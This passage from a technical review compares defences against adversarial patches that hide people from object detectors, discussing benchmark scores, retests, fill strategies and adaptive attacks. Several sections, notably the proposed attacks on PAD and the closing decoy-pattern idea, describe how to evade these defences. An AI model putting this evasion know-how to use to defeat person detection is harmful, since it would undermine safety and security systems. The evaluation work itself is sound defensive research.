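| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
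| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are practically tied. NAPGuard had the best mean on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. But NutNet's worst case is nearly nine points better than any other defence's.

The defences differ more clearly in speed. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so it would need more than twelve hours to process one minute of video at 25 frames per second. SAC was the fastest defence, and NutNet was among the fastest.

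A defence can also make a detector less accurate under attack. YOLOv7, the detector that resisted the patches best, had an AP under attack of 65.14 without a defence, 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender. NutNet lowered YOLOv7's score on clean images by more than eight points, so it probably reduced accuracy more by erasing useful content than it improved it by removing patches.

The rise from 30.74 to about 76 probably overstates what the best defences achieve. Zheng and colleagues also list five of the eight main attacks separately, and the undefended scores for those five average 51.9. Even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero, the average over all eight would be 32.4, which is above the stated baseline. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, but the baseline may leave out the weaker attacks, or the separate figures may cover fewer detectors. On those five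 attacks, NutNet and PAD each add about 25 points, NAPGuard 23 and SAC 9. These gains are much smaller than the gains over the stated baseline, though the ranking of the four defences hardly changes.

### A retest that disagrees about NutNet

*False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the same defences against eleven patches on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8n and DETR. NutNet lowered AP below the undefended level in 22 of the 33 patch-detector combinations, while PAD raised it in all 33.

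Jing and Wang had an interest in this result, since they also led the work on PAD and were promoting a new defence of their own, but the difference is too large to ignore. NutNet's results depend heavily on its thresholds, which may need adjusting for each new set of pictures, so it may not reach the benchmark's 76.53 on a different camera.

### Why the best patch finder did not protect people best

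NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence in the benchmark. NutNet was average at locating them, but attacks against it had the lowest success rate. The table shows this for the five attacks that Zheng and colleagues list separately. "Overlap" is the IoU between the defence's mask and the real patch, pooled over all pictures and multiplied by 100.

| Patch | AP, no defence | NAPGuard, overlap / AP | NutNet, overlap / AP |
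|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 77.18 / 79.21 | 18.05 / 68.03 |
| Thys | 33.89 | 65.18 / 74.36 | 20.80 / 72.32 |
| Repeating texture (TC-EGA) | 44.41 | 49.23 / 68.20 | 43.79 / 80.16 |
| Dog picture (GNAP) | 73.48 | 10.59 / 81.26 | 38.86 / 80.50 |
| Pomeranian (DM-NAP) | 71.23 | 35.01 / 74.01 | 13.04 / 81.32 |

On the Thys patch, NAPGuard's overlap was three times NutNet's, but its AP was only two points higher.

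One reason is that IoU counts every wrong pixel equally. The person in the box-filling example is 80 pixels wide and 240 high, with a 60 × 60 patch on their chest. A mask that covers 80% of the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.80, but leaves 720 of the patch's pixels in the image. A mask that covers the whole patch plus 10,800 pixels of the wall behind has an IoU of only 0.25, although it removes the attack and leaves the rest of the person untouched. If the extra pixels lie on the person instead, the IoU is still 0.25, but the mask covers three-quarters of the person.

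NutNet also doesn't need to mark the whole patch, since erasing scattered pixels can be enough to break the pattern. A mask full of holes has a low IoU even when it breaks the pattern.

Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate large patches more accurately than small ones but are less effective at helping the detector find people. Filling a large patch leaves less of the person to detect.

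A defender who wants to know whether people stay visible should measure the AP for people, but AP doesn't capture all the damage a defence can do to a picture. Jing and colleagues counted how often a defence erased a noticeable area outside the patch. For a flower-shaped patch, PAD did so in 87.5% of pictures and NutNet in 99.65%. Some of the erased areas were faces. A detector can still find a person whose face is blacked out, but a guard can't identify them from the picture.

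### What to put in the region

Zheng and colleagues compared black, uniform grey (all three colour channels at 128) and inpainted fills across nine defences. Black did better than grey, while inpainting helped some defences and hurt others. The fill made little difference compared with the choice of defence. They conclude that slow, exact restoration isn't worth the time, since the aim is to remove the patch, not to recover what was behind it.

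This supports Mitsubishi Electric's choice of black, but the benchmark scores only people. Detectors are known to mistake black squares for televisions or suitcases, and these errors don't lower the AP for people. Grey or inpainting might do better in a test that counts every class.

Local gradients smoothing, which only dims sharp areas, had done worse than no defence against Thys patches in earlier tests. It came fourth in the benchmark, where Zheng and colleagues kept its method of finding the patch but replaced the dimming with the solid fill they used for other defences. They did this because most modern patches are already fairly smooth and survive further smoothing. The earlier poor results therefore seem to have come from the dimming rather than the method of finding patches.

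A good image generator may also be an exception to the finding that fills matter little. Jing and colleagues' new defence, SATED, asks a multimodal language model to point out things that don't belong in the scene. The Segment Anything Model then outlines them, and an image generator repaints them according to a written instruction such as to remove the flower-like patches from the four people. Keeping the rest of SATED the same, they compared three fills. The middle column uses an older inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding colours and edges into the hole. The scores are mAP:

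| Patch | Black | Older inpainting | Text-guided generator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thys-type ("OBJ") | 89.9 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| P1 | 83.8 | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| P2 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| P3 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 91.8 |
| T-SEA | 77.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 |

The older algorithm did better than black fill on two patches and worse on three, which agrees with the mixed results in the benchmark. The text-guided generator did best on all five, beating black fill by an average of 7.5 points. It probably does more than remove the patch, because if the instruction mentions people, it can paint a plausible torso where the patch was, which gives the detector a whole person to find.

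Telling a generator that a box contains a person would be risky in box filling, because the defender doesn't know whether it does. The generator could paint a person over a litter bin. Filling the box with black can't create a convincing person, and it takes almost no time.

### Patches that look natural or unfamiliar

Most defences gained little AP against the two dog pictures. SAC changed it by less than 0.2 points on either, and DIFFender lowered it by 6 points on the GNAP patch. NutNet raised it by 7 and 10 points, compared with 38 on the Thys patch.

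This is partly because the dog pictures are weaker attacks. AP was above 70 without any defence, so the defences had less to recover, and NutNet's final scores were higher against the dog pictures than against the Thys patch. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would still do better with a noisy patch against most of these defences.

Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches were harder to defend against because they blend in, having less unusual high-frequency detail (fine detail that changes sharply from pixel to pixel). Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in both kinds of patch and found little difference. They suggest instead that natural-looking patches are harder because they differ from the patches that defenders train on.

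To test this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures by the features a neural network extracts from them. A smaller distance means that the collections are more alike. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the three noisy kinds were 57 to 75 from one another and 149 to 173 from the dog patches. The dog patches were also further from clean photographs (156 and 159) than the noisy ones were (91 to 127), so a resemblance to ordinary photographs doesn't explain why they were hard to find. FID is a rough guide here, since a collection of very similar dog pictures will tend to be far from any varied collection.

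The repeating texture made against YOLOv2 is an exception that strengthens the explanation. It doesn't look natural, but its distance from the other noisy patches was 142 or more. NAPGuard scored 47.48 against it, the defence's lowest score on YOLOv2.

Retraining provides stronger evidence. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on 60% of their pictures, leaving out two kinds of patch entirely. One was a pattern from Wu and colleagues' invisibility cloak and the other an adversarial T-shirt. These are the AP scores on the two unfamiliar patches:

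| Defence | Cloak, before / after | T-shirt, before / after |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAC | 4.17 / 71.29 | 34.27 / 64.47 |
| Adyolo | 18.29 / 22.36 | 8.19 / 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 / 73.16 | 50.21 / 70.89 |

SAC's score of 4.17 is far below the worst case in the main table, which leaves out these two attacks. The main problem can't be that the cloak pattern is rectangular while SAC's completion step expects squares, because new training examples alone fixed most of the problem.

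The variety of the training examples also mattered. SAC reached 63.19 on the cloak and 45.06 on the T-shirt when trained on the older GAP pictures. NAPGuard got worse when retrained on the APRICOT photographs, falling from 52.21 to 43.85 on the cloak.

Retraining added an average of 15.09 points across the three defences and seven attacks, or about 12.5 without SAC's very large gain on the cloak. SAC generalised far worse when Feng and colleagues retrained it on only two kinds of patch, which suggests that a patch finder needs to be trained on many kinds. Neither result measures how well the retrained versions would withstand patches trained against them.

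### Patches that create a person

Zheng and colleagues also tested one appearing attack, a patch trained to make YOLOv2 detect a person in an empty scene. The AP for these false detections should be zero, but it was 35.43 without a defence. It fell to 0.0 with PAD or NutNet, 1.04 with NAPGuard and 18.23 with SAC. Adyolo left it at 35.13 because its patch finder still detects people and classified the patch as a person.

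This is an advantage over box filling and ObjectSeeker, which both keep the false box from the original picture. However, it was tested on only one patch, and NutNet's result again depends on its thresholds.

### Printed patches and small people

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro. They used five light levels, distances from 3 to 9 metres and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A patch is most effective when it faces the camera directly, as it would on a person walking towards the camera. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences.

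Defences that did well on digital pictures generally did well on printed patches too, apart from PAD, which often erased people along with the patches. But the printed test had 540 frames, or 18 per patch, spread over many combinations of light, distance and angle, so it can show broad trends but not reliable differences between similar defences.

Small people are a bigger problem than printing. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tried PAD on high-resolution driving pictures, where pedestrians take up little of the frame. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender:

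| Pictures | Before PAD | After PAD |
|---|---:|---:|
| INRIA | 23.25 | 18.02 |
| KITTI | 38.37 | 50.68 |
| BDD100K | 60.04 | 57.32 |
| nuImages | 54.44 | 48.05 |
| A2D2 | 43.12 | 48.40 |

On two of the four driving sets, the attack succeeded more often with PAD than without it. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes blacked out buildings behind the pedestrians. The benchmark doesn't test for these failures, because its pictures are small and every patch is a workable size.

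### The certified defences in the same test

Zheng and colleagues tested DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker in a separate experiment with one or two T-SEA patches. On YOLOv3 with one patch, AP was 32.20 without a defence, 68.50 with DetectorGuard, 69.16 with ObjectSeeker and 87.42 with NutNet. DetectorGuard's score is hard to interpret because it only raises an alarm, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they converted alarms into AP.

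With a second patch, ObjectSeeker's score fell only to 68.91, and NutNet's fell to 84.04. This is weak evidence against the reports that several remote patches defeat ObjectSeeker, because nobody had placed these patches to defeat its masks. The second patch also made little difference to the undefended detector, whose AP fell from 32.20 to 29.83.

### How Zheng and colleagues modelled informed attackers

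Where a defence's inventors had already published an adaptive attack on it, Zheng and colleagues reused that attack. They designed the others themselves.

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | The inventors' own attack | Easily bypassed |
| NAPGuard, Adyolo | Add the patch finder's output to the loss | Weakened |
| PAD | Keep the patch similar to its surroundings in content and appearance | Largely unaffected |
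| Local gradients smoothing | Penalise roughness in the patch | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi, Zmask | The inventors' own attacks | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | The inventors' own attack | Less affected than NutNet |
| NutNet | The inventors' own attack | More affected than DIFFender |

They plot the AP before and after each attack but don't list the values, so the outcomes can only be compared roughly.

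NAPGuard and Adyolo are ordinary neural networks, so the attacker can backpropagate from the finder's output to the patch and lower both the person's score and the patch's own score. SAC's inventors had already shown how to get gradients past its threshold. Surprisingly, the same attack lowered SAC's result by only one point in their paper. They made each patch for one picture and one random position, whereas Zheng and colleagues made one patch for all pictures and put it on every person. SAC's training may have covered patches made for a single picture much better.

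"Easily bypassed" may mean that SAC loses much but not all of its benefit. *PBCAT* found that SAC still added about 20 points under an adaptive attack on Faster R-CNN.

According to Zheng and colleagues, Jedi and Zmask held up because a patch without the traits these defences look for is a weak patch, which has nothing to do with gradients. The high score that *PBCAT* reports for Jedi under attack fits this explanation. But Jedi and Zmask, like DIFFender, gave little protection to begin with, so they had less to lose.

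### Is PAD robust or only awkward to attack?

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its use of the Segment Anything Model and of differences in content, which make gradients hard to optimise. A different attack method might avoid this obstacle. A defence is robust if no patch within the threat model beats it. When gradients are hard to compute, many patches that beat the defence may exist even if no one has found one.

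The attack on PAD never used PAD's output. It made the patch resemble its surroundings, on the assumption that this would shrink the mask. That assumption is reasonable, but PAD's formulas suggest that it responds mostly to busy texture. If so, the attack may have optimised for the wrong property. Tramèr and colleagues' work shows how easily a poor objective can make an adaptive attack fail, so one failed attack with a substitute objective is weak evidence that PAD is robust.

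Several stronger tests are possible. An attacker could run the real PAD forwards and treat its mask as fixed when computing gradients, which would optimise the patch to work through the pixels PAD leaves uncovered. They could train a fast network to imitate PAD's masks and attack that network instead. Or they could avoid gradients by making small random changes to the patch and keeping those that lower the detector's score for the person after PAD has run.

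All of these are slow because PAD is slow. Training a patch for 500 rounds on 100 pictures means running the defence 50,000 times, which takes about 17 days at 30 seconds per run. An attacker with 20 computers could finish in a day. The computing time may explain why nobody has reported such an attack, and it would fall if someone made PAD fast enough to use.

PAD tends to mistake people for patches, so an attacker may not need to evade it. Wearing a pattern that makes this mistake more likely could cause PAD to erase the wearer. Zheng and colleagues designed their attack only to keep PAD from finding the patch.

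PAD withstood one sensible attack similar to those that beat several other defences. That result is some evidence in its favour, but its failures on driving images, against patches that weren't designed to beat it, are stronger evidence against it.

### What happened when the same idea met optical flow

In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2024) tested two defences for optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel has moved between two video frames. They tested local gradients smoothing, in its original dimming form, and ILP, which finds areas where the image gradient itself changes sharply and repaints them from their surroundings.

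Scheurer and colleagues got past the thresholds, clipping and repainting in the same way as the attack on SAC, by using simpler functions when computing gradients. Where no useful gradient remained, they added a penalty on sharp detail, so that the patch would slip under the defence's threshold. For local gradients smoothing, the attacker minimised

(similarity between the original and attacked motion) + α · (sharpness of the patch)

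The table shows four of the seven networks tested. The clean error is the average distance, in pixels, between the estimated and true motion. The other columns show how much the patch changed the estimate elsewhere in the picture. Lower values are better throughout.

| Network | Clean error, without / with smoothing | Ordinary patch, without / with smoothing | Smoothing, informed attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
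| FlowNetC | 15.42 / 16.70 | 73.74 / 3.75 | 23.36 |
| PWCNet | 13.26 / 14.61 | 2.17 / 3.34 | 4.13 |
| RAFT | 0.63 / 1.42 | 0.33 / 1.45 | 1.46 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 / 1.42 | 0.57 / 1.30 | 1.67 |

Both defences helped only FlowNetC, an old and very vulnerable network. They made the other six networks' estimates less accurate on clean pictures and less stable under attack, even when the attacker ignored the defence.

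Scheurer and colleagues traced the instability to the way local gradients smoothing rescales sharpness within each picture. In a clean street scene, the defence dims many ordinary edges. Adding a very sharp patch makes everything else look smooth by comparison, so the defence stops dimming those edges. A plain black-and-white checkerboard, with no training, was enough to cause this. It changed RAFT's estimate by 0.19 pixels without the defence and 1.45 pixels with it.

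Some of that change was an improvement, since the rest of the picture was no longer damaged. The stability measure counts any difference from the clean estimate as harm, so it makes the defence look worse under attack than it was. This problem does not affect the loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

These figures don't carry over directly to object detection. Optical flow is estimated at every pixel, so dimming edges throughout an image makes the estimate worse everywhere, while a detector can still find a person without those edges. Even with a solid fill, local gradients smoothing lowered the AP of the benchmark's detectors by only six points on clean images. Modern flow networks also resist patches well without a defence, whereas most detectors don't, so FlowNetC is the closer comparison. On FlowNetC, smoothing helped a great deal against an ordinary patch and less against an informed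 attacker. ILP lost most of its benefit against the informed attacker, with the change rising from 4.66 to 55.26.

The attack method should transfer more easily than the numbers, because it depends on how the defence finds the patch and not on the task that follows. The checkerboard suggests another attack on detectors that nobody tried in these tests. PAD always keeps the most suspicious 20% of pixels, so an attacker could hang a large, harmless, very busy pattern nearby to fill that 20%, and carry a less busy patch that hides them from the detector.
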